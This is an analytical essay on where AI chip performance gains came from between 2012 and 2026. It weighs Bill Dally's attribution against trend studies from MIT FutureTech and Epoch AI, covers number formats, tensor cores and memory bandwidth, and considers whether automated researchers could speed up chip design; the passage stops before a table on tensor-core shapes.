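# AI chip gains from architecture and number formats: how large they are, whether AI could speed them up, and when they run out

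## How AI chips improve and what counts as an experiment

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to run the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known examples are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Accelerators have become faster through process gains and design gains. A process gain comes from a better manufacturing process, which produces transistors that are smaller, faster or use less power. A design gain comes from using a given set of transistors better, through the chip's architecture, shorter number formats, skipping zeros or moving less data.

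Manufacturers develop a process by sending silicon wafers through a factory and waiting to measure what comes out, whereas chip designers can do much of their testing on computers. This difference matters for forecasting AI progress. If automated researchers, meaning AI systems that do the research and engineering work of human specialists, take over chip development, design might speed up first because it depends less on physical trials, provided that it still has gains left to find.

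### What an accelerator computes

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights set during training. To get one output, the chip multiplies an input by its weight, adds the product to a running sum, and moves on to the next input. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum goes from 0 to 1 to −2. Each multiplication and the addition that follows it is called a multiply-accumulate. When the layer processes many lists at once, it multiplies two matrices. For a batch of B lists with D numbers each, a layer with F outputs takes B × D × F multiply-accumulates.

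The multiply-accumulate is the most frequent operation in modern neural networks, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, which counts each one as two operations. NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020, has 108 processing blocks, runs at 1.41 billion clock ticks a second and performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is 1,024 multiply-accumulates per block per tick. A TPU is even more clearly built around multiply-accumulates. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, describes it as little more than a matrix-multiplying core attached to a stack of fast memory.

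### How a few bits stand for a number

A number format is the rule by which a fixed number of bits stands for a value. Floating-point formats divide the bits into a sign, an exponent and a fraction (also called the mantissa). The exponent picks a power of two, after subtraction of a constant called the bias, and the fraction picks a point between that power and the next. For most codes the value is ±2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + fraction). Here is π, as closely as a 16-bit and a 4-bit format can hold it:

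| Format | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0 | 10000 | 1001001000 | 3.140625 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

In FP16, the exponent bits encode 16, the bias is 15, and the fraction is 584/1024, so the value is 2 × 1.5703125 = 3.140625. In the 4-bit format, called E2M1 because it has two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, the exponent bits encode 2, the bias is 1, and the mantissa bit adds one half, so the value is 2 × 1.5 = 3. *4-bit floating point FP4* (Cook, 2026) lists all sixteen codes, which are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus and a minus sign, so the format has no value between 3 and 4.

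Such a format would be useless for a weight of 0.03 without a block scale factor, a multiplier that the chip stores once for a small group of numbers. With a scale of 0.01, the code for 3 stands for 0.03. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* compares the format to a tiny ruler with a handful of marks, which the scale places along the right part of the number line. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* explains that in NVFP4, the company's 4-bit format, sixteen values share one 8-bit scale, which brings the total storage to 4.5 bits per value.

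### Arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth and energy

A chip can do arithmetic only as fast as its memory delivers the numbers. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives a minimum time for the arithmetic and another for moving the data. The arithmetic takes at least the number of operations divided by the chip's arithmetic rate. Moving the data takes at least the number of bytes divided by the memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which the chip reads and writes its off-chip memory. If the two overlap perfectly, the whole job takes as long as the slower one.

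NVIDIA's H100, a GPU released in 2022, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes from memory each second. To keep all its arithmetic units busy, it has to do nearly 300 operations for every byte it fetches. Multiplying a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) by a matrix takes roughly as many operations per byte as there are tokens in the batch, as long as the batch is small compared with the matrix. So the H100 has to process about 300 tokens at once to avoid idle units.

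NVIDIA's guide gives an example for the older V100, which needs to do 139 operations per byte from off-chip memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs does 315 operations per byte at a batch size of 512, so arithmetic limits the speed. At a batch size of 1, the same layer does only one operation per byte. The V100 moves about 0.9 trillion bytes a second, so it does about 0.9 trillion operations a second out of the 125 trillion it can do in principle, and more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

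Small batches are common because a language model writes its answer one token at a time. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026) argue that generating these tokens is inherently limited by memory, while reading the prompt is often limited by arithmetic. They add that the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has been widening, with the 64-bit arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's GPUs rising 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 and their bandwidth 17-fold.

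A data centre has a fixed power supply, so the energy per operation also limits how many operations it can run per second, regardless of the speeds listed on chip data sheets. Moving data farther takes more energy. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the energy of an off-chip memory access at roughly a hundred times that of an on-chip access.

Shorter number formats ease all of these limits at once. Moving from 16 to 8 bits halves the bytes per number, reduces the energy per operation and, on many chips, doubles the arithmetic rate. The balance between moving data and doing arithmetic hardly changes. In the textbook's worked example for Google's TPU v5e, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at a batch of 240 tokens with 16-bit numbers and 243 with 8-bit ones.

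All these rates are peak performance, the figure on the data sheet. Delivered performance is the rate a real workload reaches, and Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* says real workloads almost never reach the peak. It gives the example of gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model that divides part of its work into pieces 64 numbers wide. Google's recent TPUs work best on multiples of 256, so the model runs on them below their potential.

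A new number format can raise a chip's peak speed far more than it speeds up training. NVIDIA's paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives the 4-bit matrix units of the company's Blackwell GPUs a peak rate four or six times that of BF16, a common 16-bit format. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes training a small language model with NVFP4, reports an overall gain of about 20% over BF16. That would be expected if the faster arithmetic had affected only about a fifth of the running time. Only the matrix products in certain layers used 4-bit numbers, and the rest of the work used higher precision.

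### From architecture study to working chip

Process gains and design gains are harder to separate in practice than by definition. A new process gives designers more transistors, but designers decide to use them for matrix units, so any split of the past gains depends partly on how one counts. Design work is easier to separate from manufacturing, because a chip project reaches the factory late.

Chip design begins with an architecture study. Engineers write a software model of the planned chip, run typical workloads through it, and choose the arithmetic units, on-chip memory and number formats. They then write the logic description, which specifies in a hardware language such as Verilog what every register on the chip will hold after each clock tick. During verification, they look for mistakes in this description by simulating test programs and, for parts that are small enough, by mathematical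 proof. In physical layout, software places the logic gates on the silicon and draws the wires between them, and engineers rework the result until signals arrive on time and power use stays within its limit. These stages overlap, and verification continues almost to the end.

At tape-out, the team hands the finished design to the factory. Any later change needs new masks, the patterned plates the factory uses to project each layer of the circuit. During manufacture, the factory prints the wafers, cuts them into chips and packages the chips. It packages large accelerators together with their memory. In the next stage, bring-up, the designers power up the first samples, run real software on them and look for faults that verification missed. A serious fault forces a respin, a second manufacturing run with changed masks, which costs money and takes months.

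### Wafer runs, simulations and training runs

"Experiment" means different things at different stages of chip development. Process engineers experiment by changing an etching step, a film thickness or an exposure, sending wafers through the factory, then measuring the transistors and counting the chips that work. A wafer for a leading-edge chip goes through hundreds of steps over weeks or months. Engineers shorten many tests by running only the steps in question, and computer models of transistors help them choose which recipes to try, but they still have to confirm the results on real wafers. Research is experiment-bound when its pace depends on waiting for trials like these.

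Designers test chip designs in simulators and emulators, neither of which requires manufacturing the chip. A simulator is a program that works through the logic description one clock cycle at a time, far more slowly than the finished chip will run. An emulator is a machine with reprogrammable hardware set up to behave like the design, and it is fast enough to start an operating system. A company can run as many simulations at once as its computers can handle, and an automated researcher could read one result and start the next test within minutes.

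Number formats need another kind of experiment. Someone has to train a neural network in the format, because simulating the circuit cannot show whether the network will still learn with such coarse numbers. This can be done before the chip exists, since software such as Pychop, the library Cook used for his table, emulates short formats on ordinary hardware.

NVIDIA's test of NVFP4, a 4-bit format, gives an idea of the scale of these experiments. The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, and an otherwise identical model in an 8-bit format for comparison. The 4-bit model's error stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model scored nearly three points lower on coding tasks, a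 gap the researchers suspect is noise.

These trials run on computers, but they are slow. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, one such run takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, or three weeks on a thousand H100s at 40% of their peak. Researchers can't always use a smaller test instead. Training diverged when NVIDIA put every linear layer into 4 bits, so the team kept 16% of them at higher precision. It also used a transform that spreads extreme values over their neighbours. Giving the transform random signs made no difference in small models but helped in larger ones over longer runs, so a small trial would have missed the benefit. A year later, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a comparison of competing recipes, still lists as a limitation that it tested only medium-scale models.

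### The chip-technology feedback loop

The fullest account of the idea that automated researchers could speed up chip progress comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a chip-technology feedback loop in which AI does the semiconductor industry's research, the industry makes better chips, and those chips run more and better AI, which does further chip research. The loop covers all the thinking work at companies such as NVIDIA (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the lithography machines that print them). It leaves out building more factories, which Forethought treats as a separate loop of chip production.

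Forethought expects the chip loop to turn more slowly than the software loop. A software improvement has to wait for a new model to be trained, which takes about three months. With a chip improvement, factories need months to adopt the new technology and many more months to print enough new chips to matter, and new factories take years to build. Forethought also expects automation to reach chip research later because the tasks are more varied, much of the knowledge is passed on through apprenticeship outside the AI companies, and hardware experiments have to take place in the physical world.

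That last reason applies to wafer runs but not well to simulation and training runs, so it is too broad for the loop as a whole. Forethought makes this distinction in an appendix, noting that a factory can often start printing a new chip design without delay, whereas an improvement from ASML must first be built into a machine and installed in a factory. By this reasoning, chip design should speed up before process technology does. Some design gains do not need new chips at all, since a better recipe for 4-bit training works on chips that customers already own.

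Whether faster design work would sustain itself is harder to say. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate r, the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. With an r of 3, doubling the total effort multiplies output by eight. If r is above 1, progress accelerates once AI does the research. They start from past improvements in computing per dollar, which give an r of about 5 for all inputs. They assume that human thought makes up 60% of those inputs, which lowers r to 3, and they double it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models. They then lower it to 4 because the easiest gains are found first, and somewhat further in deference to experts who see limits approaching. They conclude that r is "comfortably above 1" and estimate about a 65% chance that progress would accelerate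 on its own.

They call this a rough research note, and the adjustments are clearly guesses. Computing per dollar also combines gains from better transistors, better architecture and cheaper production, so we can't infer from an r of 4 for all three together that r is above 1 for design alone.

It might not be, for several reasons. Design also involves waiting, because every new chip has to be manufactured and brought up, and a large training run occupies accelerators that could be used for other work. The remaining gains may also be small. A 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches one bit. And if Ma and Patterson are right about the bottleneck, faster arithmetic will do little to speed up a model that is writing an answer. Three of the four remedies they propose are new kinds of memory or new ways of stacking memory and logic, which manufacturers would have to learn to make.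 Progress in memory has already slowed. The capacity of a DRAM chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but the quadrupling that began with the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten.

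## NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from 2012 to 2026: where the gains came from

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, estimates that the company's GPUs became 1,000 times faster in the decade to 2022, and that better manufacturing contributed only 2.5x. His multiplication is correct, but his factors don't all measure the same thing, and under other reasonable ways of counting, manufacturing contributed two to twelve times as much. The split matters because if design has driven nearly all the progress in AI chips, as Dally's estimate implies, automated researchers who speed up design would speed up most of that progress.

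### Dally's two accountings

Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the chip conference Hot Chips, compared the H100 with the K20X, a GPU from 2012. The K20X can do 3.94 trillion operations a second and the H100 can do 4,000 trillion. Dally attributed the difference to four factors, which Merritt also gives in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on NVIDIA's blog. Dally (2026), in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, extended the comparison to Blackwell, the generation after the H100, and raised the total gain to about 5,000x in twelve years.

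| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16x | 32x |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | not stated (about 13x implied) |
| Process | 2.5x | 3x |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x |
| Two dies sold as one GPU | none | 2x |
| Total | 1,000x | about 5,000x |

The 2023 factors multiply to exactly 1,000. The four factors Dally gave in 2026 multiply to 384, so complex instructions must have contributed about 13x to bring the total to 5,000x. That is close to the 12.5x he gave in 2023, which would make the total 4,800x.

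The number format shrank from 32 bits on the K20X to 8 bits on the H100 and 4 bits on Blackwell. Complex instructions are those of the tensor cores, which multiply small matrices with a single instruction. This spreads the energy used to fetch and decode the instruction over many multiply-accumulates. The factor for sparsity assumes that the hardware can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Blackwell also puts two dies in one package, each about as large as a lithography machine can print. NVIDIA counts the pair as one GPU, about which Dally admitted that "we kind of cheated a little bit".

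Dally used performance per watt to measure the gain from better manufacturing processes. He pointed to the spacing of the metal wires on the chip, which shrank by slightly less than 3x. He dismissed the nanometre figures in the process names as partly made up. Those fell from 28 for the K20X to 4 for Blackwell, which would imply a gain of about 7x.

The 2026 figures come from a machine-generated transcript with some obvious errors. For example, it lists the Maxwell generation's speed as six petaflops, which is a thousand times too high according to Dally's own 2023 slides. The 5,000x total looks right, since the K20X performs four trillion operations a second, and 5,000 times that is the 20,000 trillion NVIDIA advertises for Blackwell.

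The 32x that Dally gave for number formats is harder to reconstruct. He said that halving the number of bits cuts the energy of an operation to about a quarter, because the work in a multiplier grows with the square of the number's length. He counted 4x each for the steps from 32 to 16 bits and from 16 to 8, and almost 4x for the step from 8 to 4. Together these make nearly 64x, almost twice his figure. Counting only 2x for the last step would give 32x.

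Dally estimated that the computation needed to train a leading model grew ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2024. Even a 5,000x gain per GPU leaves a factor of 2,000, which came from using more GPUs at once.

### What the 1,000x leaves out

Merritt describes the 1,000x as a gain in single-GPU performance on AI inference (running trained models). Dally's chart, however, plots each chip's peak rate in the fastest format it supports. The axis is labelled as 8-bit operations throughout, but the bars show 32-bit arithmetic for the K20X, 16-bit for the 2017 V100 and 8-bit for the H100. A gain in peak rate doesn't guarantee that any workload speeds up by the same amount. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that AI training reaches between 20% and 70% of a chip's peak.

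The difference is largest when a language model answers a single user, because memory bandwidth then sets the speed. The K20X reads 0.25 trillion bytes a second and the H100 reads 3.35 trillion, a gain of 13x. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 gives another 4x. The H100 would therefore generate text about 54 times as fast as the K20X, rather than 1,000 times, if the K20X could hold the model.

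Software can raise delivered performance without changing a chip's peak. Dally's 2023 slides include results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times real training jobs. In two and a half years, better software alone made the same A100 GPUs up to 2.5 times faster. That equals the factor he gives for ten years of process gains, but his accounting leaves it out because it covers only peak performance.

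The H100 reaches 4,000 trillion operations a second only when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. For ordinary dense matrices, its peak is about 2,000 trillion, a 500x gain over the K20X.

The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. As Dally said in Singapore, NVIDIA had designed its 2012 chips for graphics and scientific computing, which need long number formats. Some of the gain therefore came from turning a graphics chip into an AI chip, which can happen only once. Google showed how large this gain was with its first TPU, made in a 28-nanometre process like the K20X. Epoch AI lists it at 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second in 2015, 23 times the K20X's rate, at about a third of the power. Since the process was no better, Google got at least 23x from design. The comparison somewhat favours the TPU, which could run trained models but not train them.

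The rate of progress is much lower when measured from the TPU. Dense 8-bit throughput rose from the TPU's 92 trillion operations per second to the H100's 1,980 trillion, a gain of about 21x in seven years, or roughly 50% a year. Dally's 1,000x in ten years is 100% a year.

Dally explains his format, instruction, process and sparsity factors as savings in energy, so their product should equal the gain in operations per watt. The K20X uses 235 watts and the H100 uses 700, so operations per watt rose about 340x, even with sparsity included. The other 3x came from using more power, which isn't on Dally's list, so some of the factors on it must be too large.

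### Transistors and power per chip

The list also omits the growth in transistor count, apart from Blackwell's second die. NVIDIA's published specifications show how fast the count grew. The rates in this table are for dense 16-bit arithmetic, except for the K20X, which had no fast 16-bit mode, so its 32-bit rate is used.

| GPU | Year | Transistors (billions) | Power (watts) | Trillion operations per second | The same per billion transistors |
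|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 7.1 | 235 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 | 300 | 21 | 1.4 |
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 | 300 | 125 | 5.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 | 400 | 312 | 5.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 700 | 989 | 12.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 10.8 |

The H100 has 11 times as many transistors as the K20X. Its die is about one and a half times as large, and the rest of the increase came from packing transistors more densely. The B200, a Blackwell GPU, has 29 times as many transistors as the K20X, and its successor Rubin, with 336 billion, has 47 times as many.

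The last column shows that design gains arrived in bursts. The V100 came a year after the P100, used the same power and, by Dally's classification, belonged to the same 16-nanometre generation. It did six times as many 16-bit operations per second with 38% more transistors because NVIDIA had added tensor cores. The A100 did no more operations per transistor than the V100, but the H100 did about twice as many, partly because it ran at a higher clock speed.

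The B200 did slightly worse than the H100 by this measure. It has 2.6 times as many transistors and does 2.3 times as many dense 16-bit operations, so the extra transistors are enough to explain the whole gain at a fixed format. NVIDIA's headline rate for the B200 is 5 times the H100's, and most of the gain beyond 2.3x comes from the step from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

The transistor count also helps to explain the error in the 16x factor for number formats. On the H100, halving the length of the numbers doubles the rate, so going from 32 to 8 bits gives 4x rather than 16x. Keeping Dally's factors of 12.5x for instructions and 2x for sparsity gives 4 × 12.5 × 2 = 100x, which leaves about 10x for process and power. That is close to the 11-fold growth in transistors.

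### Dividing the credit

The share of the 1,000x gain that came from manufacturing depends on what would have happened without better manufacturing, which can be estimated in several ways. The factors multiply, so they are easiest to compare in doublings. A gain of 1,000x is about ten doublings, and Dally's 2.5x for the manufacturing process is 1.3 of them.

| What counts as the process gain, K20X to H100 | Process | Everything else | Process share of ten doublings |
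|---|---|---|---|
| Dally's estimate from performance per watt | 2.5x | 400x | 1.3 |
| Plain 32-bit operations per watt | 5.7x | 180x | 2.5 |
| Number of transistors | 11x | 90x | 3.5 |
| Plain 32-bit operations per second | 17x | 60x | 4.1 |
| Transistors times clock speed | 30x | 33x | 4.9 |

"Plain" means without tensor cores. Epoch AI lists the K20X at 3.9 trillion such operations a second and the H100 at 67 trillion, a 17x gain using the old format and the old kind of arithmetic unit. The H100 has 16,896 of these units, compared with 2,688 in the K20X, and runs them at 2.7 times the clock speed.

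None of these measures isolates manufacturing. The 17x includes the effect of tripling the power, and the 5.7x includes improvements that NVIDIA's engineers made to the ordinary arithmetic units. Clock speed depends on the process, but also on the power supply and on how the designers divide the work between clock ticks. So 30x almost certainly overstates manufacturing's contribution. The plain 32-bit rate also has a bias that tends to understate it, because NVIDIA has been giving more of the chip to tensor cores. The B200 does 62 trillion plain 32-bit operations a second, fewer than the H100, despite having 128 billion more transistors.

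Dally's measure is how much less energy the same circuit would use in a newer process, which is sensible for a data centre with a fixed power supply. But it doesn't count the additional circuits that smaller transistors make room for as a gain from manufacturing. The H100's tensor cores would not have fitted within the K20X's 7.1 billion transistors.

The number of transistors seems the better measure for forecasting what automated designers could do alone, because if manufacturing stopped improving, designers would have to work with roughly the number of transistors they have now. By this measure, designers contributed about 90x from 2012 to 2022, or 57% a year. Shorter number formats account for 4x of this, if each halving of length counts as a doubling of the rate, and sparsity accounts for another 2x. The remaining 11x or so came from tensor cores, higher clock speeds and everything else.

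The TPU provides a rough check. Google's engineers got 23x over the K20X with a new design in the old process. NVIDIA got 17x from newer processes, more silicon and more power while using the old kind of arithmetic unit. Multiplying the two gains and doubling for sparsity gives about 800x, fairly close to the actual 1,000x. Both gains were large, but neither alone would have come close to the total.

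### Trends across many chips

The result of comparing two chips depends heavily on which two are chosen. To avoid this problem, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT FutureTech collected specifications for 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). They fitted an exponential curve, Y = α × e^(βt), to each specification, where t is the year, so annual growth is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For 16-bit operations, β is about 0.48, which means growth of 62% a year and a doubling every 1.43 years.

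| Specification, all 102 GPUs | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations, dense | 62.3% | 1.43 |
| 32-bit operations, dense | 51.4% | 1.67 |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 |

The slow growth in power is a little misleading because many of the 102 GPUs are cards for standard servers, whose slots supply only about 300 watts. The power of each year's fastest GPU grew by 8.6% a year, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts for the B300 in 2025.

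Del Sozzo and colleagues object to the way NVIDIA mixes number formats. In 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a version of Huang's law in which GPU speed rose about 1,000x in eight years, or 138% a year. It compares the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second in 2016 with the B200's 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, with sparsity, in 2024, and covers only five GPU generations. The researchers' own highest estimate, for 16-bit operations with sparsity, is 73% a year. They argue that counting shorter formats as progress is questionable for the past and plainly wrong for forecasts, because numbers can't keep getting shorter.

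The objection is fair for forecasts but seems too strict for the past, since a customer who can run a model in 8 bits instead of 16 gets more work out of the chip. The researchers' own series also has this problem. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit rates for those years, and the 62% includes the gain from halving the format from 32 bits to 16.

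Epoch AI got a much lower figure for 16-bit arithmetic, 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Its database covers chips from many companies and puts tensor cores in a separate series. Del Sozzo and colleagues instead switch to the tensor-core rate as soon as a GPU has one, noting that tensor cores and ordinary arithmetic units compete for space on the same chip. Epoch's separation is imperfect, because its 16-bit series lists the B200 at its tensor-core rate and the H100 without tensor cores. But its 2023 study found the same doubling time for plain 32-bit arithmetic, where this mix-up can't occur.

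Epoch treats tensor cores and shorter formats as steps on top of the slower trend. Compared with plain 32-bit arithmetic, its trend lines are about 6x higher for TF32 (a 19-bit format for tensor cores), 11x for 16-bit tensor arithmetic and 13x for 8-bit integers. Epoch estimates that these steps account for about half of the overall improvement since chipmakers introduced them. It reports that the H100 is 59x faster with 8-bit integers than with plain 32-bit arithmetic, but the rates in its own table give only about 30x, probably because the 59x figure counts sparsity.

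These steps do not isolate the effect of short formats. According to Epoch's 2023 study, chips with fast low-precision arithmetic also have matrix instructions, data compression and fewer data buffers, and designers optimise them for those formats. Dally gives separate factors for formats and instructions, but data on finished chips mostly combine the two.

Over ten years, Epoch's 36% a year compounds to 22x and Del Sozzo and colleagues' 62% to nearly 130x, while Dally's figure is 1,000x. The 22x comes mostly from more and faster transistors. Adding tensor cores and halving the width of the number format once brings the total to nearly 130x. Still shorter formats, sparsity and the choice of the fastest chips account for the rest of Dally's 1,000x.

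The two groups differ less on memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that it doubled every 3.4 years, and Epoch finds that it doubled about every four, so it grew five- to eightfold in a decade. In the fastest GPUs it doubled every 2.7 years, thanks to the stacks of high-bandwidth memory that NVIDIA began to use in 2016. Computing speed still grew faster than bandwidth, so the number of 16-bit operations a GPU can do for each byte it reads has been growing by about a third every year.

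### What a better process does for a whole workload

So far, all the measures of process gains have concerned arithmetic. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates instead how much faster a neural network would run if a manufacturer rebuilt the same chip in a newer process. It divides the running time into three parts, according to whether memory bandwidth, arithmetic or latency (waiting for small operations to finish) sets the pace. If b, c and l are their shares of the time, and B, C and L are the factors by which the new process speeds them up, then

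speedup = 1 / (b/B + c/C + l/L).

The article works this out for a move from 12 to 3 nanometres. It attributes 26% of a language model's running time to bandwidth, 64% to arithmetic and 10% to latency. Bandwidth gets no speedup, since a 12-nanometre chip can connect to much the same memory as a 3-nanometre one. Arithmetic speeds up 14.5x, because 6.7 times as many units fit into the same area and each runs 2.165 times as fast. Latency improves 2.6x, on the assumption that the gain grows with the square root of the added area. The new running time is 0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6 = 0.34 of the old one, so the model runs 2.9 times as fast, compared with the 8x that three generations of doubling would have suggested.

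About three-quarters of the new running time is spent waiting for memory, so the result depends largely on the assumption that bandwidth stays fixed. If bandwidth doubled over the same period, the formula would give 4.7x. Keeping bandwidth fixed makes sense for isolating the effect of better logic transistors, but a full account of process gains would also include improvements in memory manufacturing.

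The 2.9x is also a best case for the transistors. According to the article's figures, each transistor at 3 nanometres still uses 43% of the power it used at 12. With 6.7 times as many transistors on the chip, total power would almost triple even without an increase in clock speed.

The model's developers tested it on the step from the V100 to the A100, and it did reasonably well. For BERT, a language model from 2018, it predicted a speedup of 2.3x and they measured 2.1x. For image recognition with ResNet-50, it predicted 2.0x and they measured 1.7x. Its prediction was clearly too high for a recommendation system, at 1.8x when they measured 1.2x. BERT reads text but does not write it token by token as today's chatbots do, so for chatbots the bandwidth share would often be larger and the gain from a new process smaller.

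The article then covers how far design could go without a better manufacturing process, using the example of Galileo, a chip that exists only in simulation. Galileo has many simple cores that each process short rows of numbers, and small control processors that send data to the cores before the cores request it. It lacks much of the hardware that a GPU uses to manage thousands of threads, including the large register files.

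The researchers simulated one version to match the A100. It had 2,048 cores, about the same peak rate as the A100 and a die of 498 square millimetres at 12 nanometres, whereas TSMC makes the A100 at 7 nanometres. Across the MLPerf tasks, it was on average 2.5 times as fast as the A100 at inference and 2.2 times as fast at training, and it did six to seven times as much work per unit of energy. Since the peak rates were nearly equal, the speedup came from keeping the arithmetic units busier.

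A larger version was compared with the 5-nanometre H100, and here Galileo's older process became a handicap. Even at 830 square millimetres, about the largest die that manufacturers can print, its peak was only 590 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 756 trillion for the version of the H100 in the comparison. The simulated chip was still 1.4 times as fast at inference and 1.1 times as fast at training. It was slower than the H100 at training BERT, where NVIDIA used 8-bit arithmetic, but according to the article Galileo could use 8-bit arithmetic too.

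These results compare a simulated chip with published results for real ones. Galileo's speed, area and power come from models, and nobody has written production software for it or manufactured it. A real chip would probably lose some of the 2.5x, and the 1.1x advantage in training is too small to rely on. The study makes it plausible that a better design can make up for one or two generations of manufacturing at least once, but it doesn't show that designers could keep doing so.

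### Where the estimates agree

Manufacturing accounts for at most about half of the doublings in peak arithmetic from 2012 to 2022 under every method, even counting all the additional transistors and the full increase in clock speed as manufacturing gains. Everything else contributed 33x to 400x, or 42% to 82% a year. That range includes some gains from higher power, so design alone contributed less, especially at the top end. Memory bandwidth grew far more slowly than arithmetic under every method.

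Dally's claim that design contributed more than manufacturing therefore holds up, but the margin is much smaller than 400 to 2.5. It is less clear that the past rate is a good guide to future gains. Part of the gain came from rebuilding a graphics chip for AI, and 16-bit output per transistor did not rise between the H100 and the B200. Dally said at Hot Chips that he expected progress to continue through still simpler number formats, more sparsity and better memory circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will last, because they see shorter formats and multi-die packages as short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns.

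## Tensor cores and Google's TPU: less energy spent on instructions and data movement

Dally's 12.5x gain from complex instructions comes from reducing work other than arithmetic. In 2012, a GPU used far more energy to prepare each multiplication than to carry it out. NVIDIA's tensor cores and Google's TPUs both cut this overhead, and TPUs also reduce how far data travels. These savings run out once the overhead is close to zero, and instruction overhead is already close to zero.

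### More arithmetic per instruction

Dally estimates that a GPU uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch its operands, but only 1.5 picojoules to do a 16-bit multiply-add. He converts all his figures to a 45-nanometre process to exclude the effect of better transistors. CPUs use much more energy per instruction than GPUs. An ARM core uses about 250 picojoules, nearly 8,000 times the energy of a 16-bit integer addition.

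Around 2015, NVIDIA added an instruction that multiplies four pairs of numbers and sums the products. The V100's tensor cores, introduced in 2017, have an instruction that multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds the result to a third. That instruction performs 128 operations, because each of the 16 numbers in the result takes four multiplications and four additions.

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | With 30 pJ overhead | Per operation (pJ) | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Overhead as share of total |
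|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 15.8 | 2,000% | 95% |
| Four-element dot product | 8 | 6 | 36 | 4.5 | 500% | 83% |
| 4×4 matrix multiply | 128 | 110 | 140 | 1.1 | 27% | 21% |

Dally lists overheads of 2,000%, 500%, 22% and 16%, the last for a matrix instruction that works on integers. The first two figures compare overhead with arithmetic, but the last two are shares of the total, which makes the fall look steeper than it was. The change of measure doesn't affect energy per operation, which fell 14-fold from the first entry to the last, close to the 12.5x he credits to complex instructions.

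In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk, Dally put the overhead of NVIDIA's current GPUs at about 11%. Removing all of it would make the chip 1.12 times as efficient (1/0.89) if the 11% is a share of the total, or 1.11 times if it is relative to the arithmetic. Cutting overhead has already improved efficiency by more than 10x, but a team of automated researchers that found the perfect instruction set would gain only about 1.1x more.

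The estimate assumes that the 30 picojoules stay constant, which they probably don't. A multiply-add needs three numbers and the 4×4 instruction needs 48, so fetching them must take more energy. The V100 also seems to use a lot of energy that the table leaves out. Its data sheet lists 300 watts and 125 trillion operations a second, which works out to 2.4 picojoules per operation. That is more than twice the 1.1 in the table, even though the chip's transistors are much better than those of a 45-nanometre process. Much of the extra energy must go on moving data.

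*NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025) reports that NVIDIA added tensor cores to the V100's design only a few months before tape-out. If so, one of the largest design gains in the history of GPUs took little engineering time once NVIDIA had decided on it.

### Larger matrices and fewer reads

Later tensor cores work on larger matrices, which reduces data movement as well as instructions. Multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix takes M × N × K multiply-accumulates and reads M × K + K × N inputs. If the hardware reads each input only once, it does MN/(M + N) multiply-accumulates per input. This table uses the shapes Patel and Chen give for 16-bit numbers, and the largest is for the H100.

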